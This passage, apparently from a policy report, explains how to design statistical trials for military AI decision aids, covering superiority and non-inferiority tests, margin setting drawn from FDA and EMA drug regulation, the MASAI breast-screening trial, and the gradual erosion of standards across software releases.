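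A fuller version appeared in June 2026 in *INSIGHT*, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering. It combines seven ways of classifying roads with three ways of choosing a detour, which makes 21 arrangements, and runs each environment 5,000 times. In one arrangement the human approves or redoes the software's classifications, in another the software passes its doubtful cases to the human, and in a third each takes the types of terrain assigned to it in advance. The underlying accuracy ranges are the same throughout:

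| Terrain | Rested human (% correct) | Software (% correct) | Human's lead, middle of range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky | 70–85 | 55–75 | 12.5 |
| Grassy | 75–85 | 65–75 | 10 |
| Wooded | 65–75 | 55–75 | 5 |
| Swampy | 65–70 | 60–70 | 2.5 |
| Sandy | 70–80 | 80–85 | -7.5 |

Changing only the human's role changed both the travel time and the number of bombs hit. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) adds that the results of human-AI combinations do not simply fall between the human-only and AI-only results. Testers therefore can't work out the team's score from the two solo scores.

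The best arrangement also depended on the length and setting of the mission. On small maps, all the arrangements hit similar numbers of bombs. On larger maps, the simulated human tired, and the arrangements with a human working alone or as approver did worse, while the software alone held steady. When the researchers replaced mixed terrain with sand, about 70 percent of the pairs of arrangements differed clearly in how their bomb counts changed, compared with only 12 percent when they replaced it with swamp.

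The human was simulated, so the decline on large maps follows largely from the researchers' assumptions about fatigue. Each decision lowers the bottom of the human's accuracy range by 0.3 points and the top by 0.2, so the midpoint falls by 0.25. At that rate, the human's lead is gone after 20 decisions on wooded ground and after 40 on grass. Real operators may tire faster or slower, but the example shows that a short trial could favour a human role that fails on a long mission. The simulation also assumes that both partners' confidence matches their accuracy perfectly, which probably makes arrangements that pass doubtful cases from one partner to the other look better than they would in practice.

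### In the Moment: whether people will delegate

Some decisions have no correct answer to score an algorithm against. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, studies these decisions in its In the Moment programme to find out whether people are more willing to delegate high-risk decisions to an AI system that shares their priorities. In October 2025, DARPA worked with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on trials with military medics at two sites in England, which the laboratory describes in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* (2026).

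The researchers measured each participant's priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Participants might have to decide whether to treat an injured attacker before a victim, or whether to favour a casualty from a similar military background. AI then imitated a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or conflicted with them. Participants reviewed the medic's responses and decided whether they would trust the medic enough to delegate, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI system.

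The laboratory's March 2026 account reports neither the number of participants nor any results. The design can show whether shared priorities encourage delegation, and hiding that the decision-maker is an AI keeps attitudes to machines from affecting participants' choices. But a medic in service would know it was an AI, so a further arm should tell participants from the start. Willingness to delegate also doesn't show that casualties do better. To justify letting the algorithm work alone, testers would need to score measurable outcomes, such as time to treatment and missed bleeding, and have experienced medics rate the rest blind, as with battle plans.

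### Using the algorithm-alone arm as a diagnosis

A middle position is to run the algorithm alone in every trial where its output can be scored, but to decide pass or fail against a comparator the force could field. Crew B would pass against the unaided operator, if the trial was large enough, and would receive the aid. Evaluators would also report how far the crew fell short of the algorithm alone and look for the cause.

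If operators who approve every output are slow and overrule good answers, Singh's work suggests that the developer could have the software pass on only its doubtful cases, or assign one kind of contact to the operator and another to the software. Neither change requires a new model. Simulation can narrow down the options cheaply, and Singh's dissertation, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, presents the testbed as a way to decide which arrangements to test further with people.

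This approach puts little pressure on anyone to fix the problem. A developer who has already passed has little reason to pay for a redesign, and a programme can record the diagnosis and continue unchanged, much as the Army kept buying IVAS headsets after a bad result. The force may then spend years fielding crews that make more mistakes than their own software, and in missile warning or casualty triage those mistakes kill people. If the pass rule required the crew to beat the algorithm, somebody would have to fix the problem or justify leaving it.

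Officials can restore some of that pressure by deciding before the trial how large a shortfall calls for action. If the shortfall were that large, the programme manager would have to explain the cause in writing and retest a new arrangement by a set date. The milestone decision authority could withhold the next purchase until that happens. Units would still benefit from the aid in the meantime.

The case for using the comparison with the algorithm alone only as a diagnosis assumes that a force cannot field the algorithm without a human. Where it could, as with overnight video logging or a drone beyond radio contact, the algorithm alone is a real alternative and should be part of the pass rule. A programme that still wants to keep the human should have to show what the human adds, using tests with planted errors, unfamiliar conditions or an adaptive enemy.

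## Requiring a proven gain, or accepting no material loss

After choosing a comparator, testers must choose between a superiority test and a non-inferiority test. A superiority test puts the burden of proof on the aid's sponsors, which protects a force from paying for an aid that does nothing. A non-inferiority test keeps the force from rejecting an aid whose benefit is in something the score doesn't measure, such as speed or staffing.

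### The tests in symbols

Let a be the aided crew's observed success rate, c the comparator's, and n the number of judgments in each arm of the trial. If the judgments are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference starts at

lower end = (a - c) - 1.96 × √[a(1 - a)/n + c(1 - c)/n].

The upper end has a plus sign before the 1.96. Let D be the true difference, which a trial of unlimited size would reveal. Testers start from an unfavourable assumption about D, called the null hypothesis, and the aid passes only if the data contradict it.

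| Test | Assumption the data must contradict | The aid passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Superiority | D ≤ 0 | the lower end is above 0 |
| Non-inferiority with margin m | D ≤ -m | the lower end is above -m |
| Equivalence with margin m | D ≤ -m or D ≥ m | the whole interval lies between -m and m |

An aid with no effect passes the superiority test about 2.5 percent of the time, and an aid that is worse by exactly the margin passes the non-inferiority test just as often. An equivalence test is useful when a difference in either direction would be a problem, such as when testers check that a simulator reproduces live results. A buyer wouldn't reject an aid for helping too much, so fielding decisions usually call for a superiority or non-inferiority test.

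Testers can check the same confidence interval for non-inferiority and then for superiority, provided they planned to do so. An aid can pass the non-inferiority test and still be demonstrably worse than no aid. If crews get 78 percent right with an aid and 80 percent without it, over 10,000 judgments each way, the interval runs from 3.1 points worse to 0.9 points worse. With a 5-point margin, the aid passes. A force might accept the loss in return for something else, but the test report should state the loss plainly.

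### A trial with 400 judgments in each arm

Suppose operators decide whether radar contacts are hostile. They get 320 of 400 right unaided (80 percent) and 324 of 400 right with the aid (81 percent). The confidence interval for the difference runs from about -4.5 to +6.5 points. The aid fails a superiority test because the interval includes zero. It passes a non-inferiority test with a 5-point margin but fails one with a 3-point margin.

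The failed superiority test does not show that the aid makes no difference. The interval in this trial runs from 45 extra errors per 1,000 judgments with the aid to 65 fewer. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a study of US operational testing, recommended discussing what each end of an interval would mean for the purchase if it were the true value.

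Treating "no significant difference" as proof of equality is more dangerous in smaller trials. If operators get 80 percent right unaided and 70 percent right with the aid, with only 50 judgments in each condition, the interval for the change in accuracy runs from about -27 to +7 points. The difference is not statistically significant, yet the aid may be making operators much less accurate. If officials accepted such a result as proof of equality, developers would have an incentive to run the smallest trial possible. A non-inferiority test removes that incentive because a smaller trial has a wider interval and is harder to pass. The DASH claim of accuracy "on par" with humans would need the same kind of test.

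The National Research Council illustrated the danger with QZ5, an invented ship-based missile system whose problems had all occurred in real programmes. The operational test had only a 60 percent chance of detecting the missile's reliability faults. It missed them, and decision-makers learned only that the statistical tests were acceptable. The navy then had to take the missile out of service for 12 months of repairs.

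To prevent this, the council recommended that test plans include a table of how likely a system is to pass at various levels of true performance. For the radar trial, with unaided operators at a true 80 percent, the table would look like this:

| Aided crew's true score | Chance of passing superiority | Chance of passing with a 5-point margin | Chance of passing with a 3-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
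| 75% | under 1% | 2.5% | under 1% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 42% | 18% |
| 85% | 46% | 96% | 85% |
| 90% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

An aid exactly as good as the unaided operator would fail more than half the time, even with the 5-point margin, so non-inferiority is hard to show in a small trial. A trial would need about 1,000 judgments in each arm to give such an aid an 80 percent chance of passing.

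These figures also depend on how much risk of error the testers accept. The National Research Council found that operational testers often used a 20 percent significance level because they lacked the resources to test at 5 or 10 percent. If testers accept a 20 percent risk of wrongly passing an aid, the lower end of the radar interval rises from -4.5 to about -1.4 points, and the same data would pass with a 3-point margin. However, one in five aids that are truly 3 points worse would also pass. A margin is therefore of little use unless the testers also state the confidence level.

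### Judgments that are not independent

The radar calculation treats the 400 judgments as independent, but judgments by the same crew tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if judgments by the same crew are no more alike than judgments by different crews, and 1 if each crew's judgments are all the same. If each crew makes k judgments, the interval widens by a factor of √[1 + (k - 1)ρ]. The table assumes ρ = 0.05 and different crews in the two arms.

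| Crews in each arm | Judgments per crew | Interval (points) | With a 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | -4.5 to +6.5 | Pass |
| 100 | 4 | -4.9 to +6.9 | Pass |
| 40 | 10 | -5.6 to +7.6 | Fail |
| 10 | 40 | -8.4 to +10.4 | Fail |

Even this weak correlation turns a pass into a fail when ten crews perform all the trial runs. Using the same crews in both arms recovers some of the lost precision.

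In its side-by-side Stryker test, the US Army planned to analyse casualties soldier by soldier. A panel of statisticians objected in *Data Analysis*, a chapter of the National Academies' review of the test, because casualties among soldiers on the same mission are correlated. The panel wanted one casualty rate per mission, which reduced the sample to 36 missions for each force.

Thirty-six missions provide little evidence if testers score each one only as a success or a failure. If the baseline force succeeded in 29 of them, the new force would need 33 successes to rule out a loss of 5 percentage points, and 35 to prove a gain, by the formula above. The Army's plan was more efficient because experts scored each mission from 1 to 8 and analysts compared the two forces on matching missions.

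### The case for a proven gain

An aid that only matches the present crew's performance still costs money and requires training time. It also gives the enemy more software to attack and the crew another thing that can break. If the sponsors promise only better judgments, and the crew's size, speed and exposure to danger stay the same, then adopting an aid that only ties with the present crew leaves the force worse off. In such cases the sponsors should have to prove a gain, especially if the aid's failures could kill people.

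Some harms also appear too late for a trial to measure. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, cites a study in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4 percent of unassisted examinations before AI became routine and 22.4 percent afterward. This was a single before-and-after study, so something else may have caused the drop. But a crew used to working with AI could also perform worse without it when a data link fails, and a proven gain at least gives officials a benefit to weigh against that risk.

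Another reason to prefer a superiority test is that careless testing can make a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Suppose an aid lowers accuracy by 8 points, but half of the aided crews switch it off. The measured loss shrinks to about 4 points. Recordings so easy that everyone scores 99 percent would also hide the loss. These faults make superiority harder to show, so a developer who has to show it has a reason to run a careful trial. Testers who choose non-inferiority need to check that crews used the aid, and to include cases hard enough to separate good crews from bad ones.

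Proving superiority doesn't require a large trial if the aid makes a big difference. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of only 685 patients, in which software that marks suspicious growths during colonoscopy raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In another trial, doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 percent. That aid might have passed a non-inferiority test with a generous margin, leaving nobody with a reason to ask why the doctors gained so little from it.

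### The case for accepting no material loss

Many military aids are meant to do something other than improve judgments. A robot that inspects a suspected roadside bomb keeps the technician away from the blast. Video software may let one operator do the work of two, and a planning tool may save minutes that matter more than a slightly better plan. If the robot identifies bombs as well as the technician does, it is worth having, but it would fail a superiority test on accuracy.

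Proving a small gain can also take an impractical amount of testing. If the radar aid's true gain is 1 point, testers would need almost 25,000 judgments in each arm for an 80 percent chance of showing it. A force that insists on proof will in practice reject aids with small benefits, including those that also save staff.

An aid that does nothing can pass a non-inferiority test if the trial is large enough. The test therefore makes sense only alongside proof of the benefit that justifies the purchase. For the radar aid, officials might require that the data rule out an accuracy loss of 5 points and also show that crews decide faster. Sponsors then couldn't use faster decisions to excuse a bad accuracy score, or the other way round. But requiring both results also makes it harder for a good aid to pass. If it has an 80 percent chance of meeting each requirement, and the two are independent,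 it has only a 64 percent chance of meeting both, so the trial has to be larger than either test alone would require.

### The MASAI trial

The clearest large human-AI trial of this kind comes from breast screening. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to have their X-rays read in one of two ways. In the control arm, two radiologists read each examination, which is standard practice in Sweden. In the other arm, software marked suspicious areas and sent each examination to either one or two radiologists. The military equivalent would be comparing a crew using legacy equipment with an AI-aided crew that is often half the size.

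The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnose before the next screening round or within two years. A lower rate is better. With a margin of 20 percent, the data had to rule out a rate 1.20 times that of standard reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95 percent interval from 0.65 to 1.18.

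The AI-supported arm therefore passed narrowly. It would have failed with a margin of 15 percent, because 1.18 is above 1.15. It also did not show superiority on this outcome, since the interval includes 1.

The confidence interval is wide because interval cancers are rare. The published rates imply about 82 in one arm and 93 in the other, so the result of a trial of more than 100,000 women depends on about 175 cases. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports a reduction of 0.21 per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. The 20 percent margin corresponds to about 0.35 more per 1,000, or one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

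An earlier analysis, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), covered workload and the cancers found at screening. In the table, sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who got the all-clear.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
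| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | Non-inferior, no proven gain |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | Higher with AI (ratio 1.09 to 1.51) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | Higher with AI (p = 0.031) |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | No difference found |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer with AI |

This is a strong result because radiologists did just over half as many readings and found more cancers, without a significant rise in false alarms. The reduction in work would have justified the system even if they had found only the same number of cancers.

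It is less clear how much the extra detection helped patients. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but was followed by only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and Sánchez points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis. Similarly, a surveillance aid could help a crew log more contacts but achieve little because just as many attackers get through.

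MASAI also shows how more data can change a trial's conclusion. According to Sánchez, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). With all the women included, the gain in detection was significant (p = 0.0021), so it would have been wrong to take the interim result as proof of equal detection.

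Some accounts of the trial presented its non-inferiority result as a proven gain. In *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, Hall (2026) wrote of "significant decreases" in interval cancers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a radiologist called the 12 percent reduction a clinically relevant improvement. An expert panel correctly described the reduction as non-significant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. A defence ministry's press office could easily make the same mistake about an aid that had only passed a non-inferiority test.

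*The tyranny of non-inferiority trials* (2024), written about medical trials, proposes dropping labels such as "non-inferiority" and calling every randomised trial "comparative". MASAI lends this some support, because "non-inferiority" poorly describes a trial that showed a clear gain in detection. But a buyer still has to decide yes or no, and without a threshold fixed in advance, officials could choose whichever reading of the confidence interval suited them.

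MASAI had no algorithm-alone arm. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, that had one. One radiologist working with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04). Both met the non-inferiority criterion. The AI alone might still find up to 7 percent fewer cancers than two radiologists, and health officials would have to weigh that against needing no radiologists to read the images.

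### What does not carry over to combat

The method carries over to military trials, but MASAI's favourable result does not. In Sweden, follow-up revealed most of the cancers that screening had missed, whereas after a battle nobody may ever learn whether a suspected launcher was real. An enemy would also change its appearance to fool the software, which tumours don't do.

Most errors in screening leave time to recover. The AI-supported arm recalled 1,110 women, of whom 338 had cancer. The other 772 were false alarms, which led to further tests. A false alarm in a targeting cell could end in an attack on civilians. A military trial would therefore need separate limits for missed threats and for attacks on the wrong target. With a single accuracy score, a gain in one could hide a loss in the other.

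No military trial is likely to match MASAI's size, and the most serious errors may be as rare as interval cancers. About 175 interval cancers among 105,934 women were barely enough to support MASAI's 20 percent margin, so a field exercise with two mistaken attacks can't support any useful margin for such attacks unless testers plant many difficult cases.

MASAI also took nearly five years, from the first women joining in April 2021 to the final results in January 2026, and it tested only version 1.7.0 of one company's software. A military aid might go through dozens of versions in that time. Science Media Centre Spain's radiologist noted that the trial used one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. Conscripts under fire could respond to an aid quite differently.

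### The burden of proof in defence testing

Defence testers already have the statistical tools for either rule. The Air Force Institute of Technology has a paper on equivalence testing. In *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs* (2013), the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) tried to clear up misunderstandings about statistical power, the chance that a trial detects a real effect.

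In 1998, the National Research Council found that defence testers sometimes assumed a system met its requirement and failed it only if the data showed otherwise. The council called this a non-standard use of the null hypothesis. This approach puts the burden of proof on the system's critics, so a trial too small to show anything produces a pass.

It also rejected two pass criteria that are more obvious. If a system only has to beat the baseline, the force may buy an improvement too small to be worth the money. If testers have to show that the system exceeds its requirement, they will reject many systems worth having. Suppose crews now score 80 percent and the requirement is 90. An aid that raised their true score to exactly 90 would pass only about one time in forty, because the lower end of the confidence interval would have to be above 90.

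The council proposed setting the threshold between the baseline and the requirement, at the lowest performance that would justify buying the system. The trial should be large enough that a system meeting the requirement will almost certainly pass. If 84 percent is the lowest score that justifies buying the system, the aided crew has to prove a gain of more than 4 points over the baseline. If the aided crew's true score is 90 percent, the trial needs about 900 independent judgments in each arm to give it a 95 percent chance of passing.

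The council was writing about systems meant to improve performance. By the same reasoning, the threshold for an aid meant to save staff or keep people out of danger falls below the baseline, which makes the trial a non-inferiority test. In both cases, officials have to decide what level of performance would make the aid worth having, and that level is seldom exactly the baseline.

Testers who know the method may still be unable to run enough trials. In another invented case, the National Research Council described a major who must confirm that a system called QZ3 is better than its predecessor. The budget allows at most 75 test runs across 36 combinations of threat, engagement and environment, or about two runs for each. The council found it hard to imagine any rigorous set of tests that could confirm superiority under such limits. The major also has 15 measures to evaluate. If testers accept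 a 5 percent risk of a false gain on each of 15 independent measures, a system with no effect has a 54 percent chance of appearing better on at least one. Testers therefore need to name the deciding measure in advance.

The council observed that the Pentagon almost never cancels a system because of test results and usually sends it back for more work. Sponsors therefore have less to fear from a strict rule, but a delay still does harm if it leaves crews without a useful aid.

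Testers can also apply different rules to different missions. The National Academies' *Improved Operational Testing and Evaluation* reports that the Army expected the Stryker force to be clearly better in urban and high-intensity missions, but expected no important difference in low-intensity ones. The panel saw no point in testing for a gain where nobody expected one. A non-inferiority test would suit the low-intensity missions, while the more demanding missions could require a proven gain. For example, an aid that finds camouflaged vehicles could be required to prove a gain in woodland and show no material loss on open ground, where crews already find nearly every vehicle. Each condition would need enough runs to support a separate conclusion, so a force with a small budget might have to test mainly in woodland.

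## How large the margin may be, and how standards can slip

A non-inferiority test protects a force only if its margin is small enough. With a margin of 15 percentage points, an aid that cut accuracy from 80 percent to 70 percent could pass. DoD's manuals on operational testing set no margin for AI aids, but drug regulators have chosen margins for decades, and much of their method applies here.

### The two-step method

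Doctors can't ethically give a seriously ill patient a placebo when an effective drug exists. A company therefore often compares its new drug with the existing one, and the regulator has to infer from that comparison whether the new drug is better than nothing. The US regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the method in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) has two steps:

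1. Estimate from past trials how much the existing drug adds over a placebo, and take the cautious end of the 95 percent confidence interval. FDA calls this M1.
2. Decide how much of that benefit patients can afford to lose. This is M2, the margin for the new trial, and it can never be larger than M1.

FDA used the method for reteplase, a heart attack drug. In earlier trials the existing drug, streptokinase, had cut the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.1. Reteplase had to keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so its trial had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than streptokinase's. It did, and FDA approved reteplase.

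Now suppose that operators classify 70 percent of radar contacts correctly with no aid and 80 percent with the aid in service. If each figure comes from about 890 independent judgments, the interval for the gain runs from 6 to 14 points. Officials decide that any replacement must keep at least half of the gain they can be confident of. The margin is then

margin = (1 - share to keep) × cautious estimate of the gain = 0.5 × 6 = 3 points.

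The current aid is at least 6 points better than no aid, and a replacement that passes is less than 3 points worse than the current aid, so the replacement should be at least 3 points better than no aid. Setting the margin at half of the measured 10-point gain would make it 5 points. If the true gain were only 6 points, a replacement could then lose most of that gain and still pass.

A smaller margin requires a larger trial. If the replacement is exactly as good as the current aid, testers need about 2,800 judgments in each arm for an 80 percent chance of passing with the 3-point margin, and about 700 with a 6-point margin. FDA acknowledges that trial size influences the choice of margin. In heart trials, the new drug usually has to preserve half of the existing drug's effect, partly because requiring more would make the trials impractically large.

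FDA is also stricter about M1 than about M2. It may accept a drug that narrowly misses M2, for example if the trial rules out a loss of more than 52 percent of the benefit instead of 50. A drug that misses M1 has not been shown to work at all. If the interval for the radar aid reached 3.1 points worse, accepting the replacement would be a matter of judgment. If it reached 7 points worse, the replacement might be no better than having no aid.

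### What the European draft changes

The European Medicines Agency, the European Union's drug regulator, has drafted a *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) that would replace its guidelines from 2000 and 2005. The consultation ended on 31 May 2026, and the agency still listed the document as a draft in August.

The draft separates the aim of showing that a new drug works at all from the aim of showing that it is not unacceptably worse than the existing drug. The European Medicines Agency already required companies to justify a margin on clinical as well as statistical grounds. Under the draft, a company pursuing the second aim that says its drug keeps half of the benefit must also explain what losing the other half would mean for patients, because half of a very large benefit may be far too much to lose. By this standard, officials would still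 have to justify the 3-point margin for the radar aid by explaining why a unit could tolerate 30 more wrong classifications in every 1,000.

The two regulators differ on whether other benefits can justify a wider margin. FDA allows a wider margin for a drug with another important advantage, such as fewer serious side effects. The European Medicines Agency would not let a company widen the margin at the planning stage for expected advantages; the company would have to demonstrate them in the trial. An example from cardiology supports the stricter view. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, describes dissolving stents that were supposed to cause fewer late blood clots than ordinary ones, a benefit that may not have existed. The same caution applies to a developer's promise that an AI aid will reduce the number of staff needed.

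Two other changes concern the analysis. *Through the looking glass* (Schumi and Wittes, 2011) reports that the old European rules required a drug to pass both among all participants and among those who followed the instructions. The draft advises against using the second group by default. In a military trial, this group would be the crews who used the aid as intended. They may be better crews, so leaving out the others could make the aid look better than it is. The agency would also rarely let a company switch to a non-inferiority test after a trial has begun, since this is often an attempt to rescue a failed superiority trial.

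### How small losses add up

Developers can update software far more often than drug companies can replace a drug, so a series of small permitted losses is a bigger danger for software. Suppose each release of the radar aid is truly 2 points worse than the one before.

| Release | True score | Loss against the previous release | Loss against the original aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | – | – |
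| First | 78% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 76% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 74% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 72% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 70% | 2 points | 10 points |

If testers compare each release only with its predecessor, every loss is within the 3-point margin and all five releases can pass, even though operators with the fifth do no better than operators with no aid. If testers instead compare each release with the original, the second release's loss exceeds the margin and it will almost certainly fail.

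The slide would usually be slow. With 2,800 judgments in each arm, a release that is truly 2 points worse has only about a one in seven chance of passing, because the confidence interval usually extends past the margin. But a developer who submitted a new candidate like this every month would get all five through in about three years on average. Testers therefore need to limit repeat attempts or use a stricter confidence level for each one.

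Medical statisticians call this erosion biocreep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The software was judged on two measures, the share of sick patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. The simulated developer made each update 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse, so every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last approved version, both measures ended well below where they began.

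Comparing every update with the first version has a different weakness, because it can approve updates that undo earlier improvements. It did this in a second simulation, where the software improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, and it performed almost as badly as approving everything. Comparing each update with the last version gave the best average performance there. The rules that controlled erosion in both cases required each update to be acceptable against every previously approved version, and limited the total risk of error across repeated tests.

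Running crew trials against every old release would be expensive. A reasonable compromise is to replay recordings through all the old releases to compare the software's own scores, and to run crew trials against only the original and the best release so far. Testers have to keep the old releases working to do this.

Standards can slip in the same way for real products. The cardiology review found many trials that compared stents or heart valves from different manufacturers, often with wide margins, and warned that standards could erode if makers test each generation only against the last. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, recommends basing the margin at least partly on the original drug's trials against placebo.

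### Why a careless trial is easier to pass

Schumi and Wittes observe that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless". Anything that hides the difference between two arms makes it harder for an aid to pass a superiority trial, but makes a bad aid look acceptable in a non-inferiority trial. The table shows how four kinds of carelessness affect the trial result for the second release above, which is truly 4 points worse than the original aid and should fail.

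| Fault in the trial | No aid | Original aid | Second release | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 80% | 76% | 4.0 points |
| Half the contacts are so easy that everyone gets them right | 85% | 90% | 88% | 2.0 points |
| Inattentive crews guess on a third of contacts, and half the guesses are right | 63.3% | 70% | 67.3% | 2.7 points |
| Scorers mark 15 percent of answers wrongly, at random | 64% | 71% | 68.2% | 2.8 points |
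| One crew in five in each aided arm uses the other arm's aid | 70% | 79.2% | 76.8% | 2.4 points |

Each fault shrinks the measured loss to less than the 3-point margin, so a large enough trial would pass the release. Noise that only makes scores vary more from day to day instead widens the interval, which makes the aid less likely to pass.

The last fault is common in medicine, where patients often switch to the other arm's treatment. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* (Mo, Lim and colleagues, 2020) reports that if 10 percent of participants switch, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5 percent to between 8 and 10 percent. Switching also makes the standard erode faster over a series of trials. In a simulated series with 30 percent switching, a treatment 40 percent less effective than the original standard had a 7 percent chance of becoming the new standard.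 Operators who distrust a new release and quietly go back to the old display would have the same effect on a military trial.

### Checking that the trial could detect a bad aid

When two arms score about the same, either both aids work or neither does. Since 1985, FDA regulations have required drug companies to address this by showing that a trial has assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a real difference of a given size.

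The most direct check is to add a third arm with no aid. If the original aid outperforms no aid by about as much as it did in earlier trials, the trial can evidently detect the difference between a useful aid and none. The European Medicines Agency calls the three-arm design scientifically ideal but often hard to justify, because some patients must go without an effective drug. A simulator trial harms nobody, so a force can use this design much more freely.

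In the table, the original aid's gain over no aid is 10 points in a sound trial, 5 when half the contacts are too easy, and about 7 with either guessing or bad scoring. The second release loses 40 percent of the measured gain in all three faulty trials, as it does in the sound one. Setting the margin as a share of the gain in the same trial, rather than a fixed 3 points, would therefore make a faulty trial less likely to pass a release that a sound trial would fail. It would also require more data, because both the gain and the loss are uncertain.

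The number of unaided judgments needed depends on how large a gain the check must confirm. If the arm with the original aid already has 2,800 judgments, about 175 unaided ones give an 80 percent chance of showing that this aid does any good. This check is too weak, because the aid would still pass it about 44 percent of the time in the trial with easy contacts. Confirming a gain of at least 6 points, the figure on which the margin is based, takes about 1,400 unaided judgments, half the size of the original aid's arm.

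Testers could also include a deliberately worsened aid, for example one that hides some of the software's correct answers, and require that it fail the trial. This checks whether the trial can detect a loss of the size that matters, whereas an unaided arm may show only that it can detect a much larger one. Crews should not know which version they have.

Testers could not reliably detect crews that switch aids from the results of either arm. In the table, switching leaves the original aid's score at 79.2 percent, almost what testers expect. They could detect the switching from software logs of which aid each crew used. The European draft calls for similar evidence when a trial has no placebo arm. The company must plan in advance to compare the existing drug's results, the participants, departures from the protocol and missing data with those of earlier trials.

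### Missing history and changing opponents

The first step of the method needs past trials comparing the existing aid with no aid, and many military aids probably have none. FDA allows substitutes in some cases. If the existing drug has beaten another active drug, that difference is a cautious estimate of its effect. Records of untreated patients may also be used, but only when the gap is very large, such as recovery rates of 10 to 20 percent without treatment and 70 to 80 percent with it. A gap between 40 and 55 percent would be too small, because a different definition of the disease or different care could explain it. By that standard, the radar aid's 70 and 80 percent could not be used to set a margin if they came from separate exercises.

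Showing that a new aid matches the one in service proves little if nobody has shown that the current aid helps. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests that researchers without a well-established standard are often better off with a superiority trial. A force whose current aid is unproven could run an unaided arm now and require the new aid to outperform that arm.

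Even good historical data go out of date. FDA warns that an old estimate of a heart drug's benefit may not hold once patients also take newer medicines. Similarly, an aid could become less useful if an opponent learns to imitate civilian radar signatures. If the original aid's gain shrinks from 10 points to 2, a replacement that is 3 points worse than the original still passes under the old margin, even though operators do 1 point worse with it than with no aid.

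A relative margin adapts to some of these changes. The FDA adopted one for later heart attack drugs because death rates were falling as care improved, and a margin fixed in percentage points would have become too generous. In the radar example, operators get 30 percent of contacts wrong with no aid and, on the cautious estimate, 24 percent with the original aid, which is 0.8 times the unaided rate. If a replacement must keep at least half of that reduction, its error rate can be at most 0.9 times the unaided rate, or 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125 times the original aid's rate. That allows 2.5 extra percentage points of error when the original aid's error rate is 20 percent, and 1.25 when it is 10 percent.

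This works only if the aid removes a steady share of errors as conditions change. FDA has some evidence of a steady effect for heart drugs, but there is little reason to expect one from an aid that an enemy is trying to defeat. Testers should therefore retest unaided operators and the old software releases against the enemy's current methods. "No worse than the original" should mean no worse than the original software performs today, since its old score of 80 percent may no longer be achievable.

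### Separate margins for separate errors

A single accuracy score treats a missed attacker and a civilian labelled hostile as the same mistake. Suppose a trial has 1,000 hostile and 1,000 civilian contacts:

| | Hostile contacts missed | Civilians labelled hostile | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current aid | 350 | 50 | 80% |
| New aid | 310 | 90 | 80% |

Accuracy has not changed, so with enough data the new aid would pass with any margin. Yet it mislabels civilians as hostile nearly twice as often. A developer could produce this result just by lowering the software's threshold for calling a contact hostile. Separate margins for the two kinds of error would reveal the trade-off, and officials could still decide to accept it.

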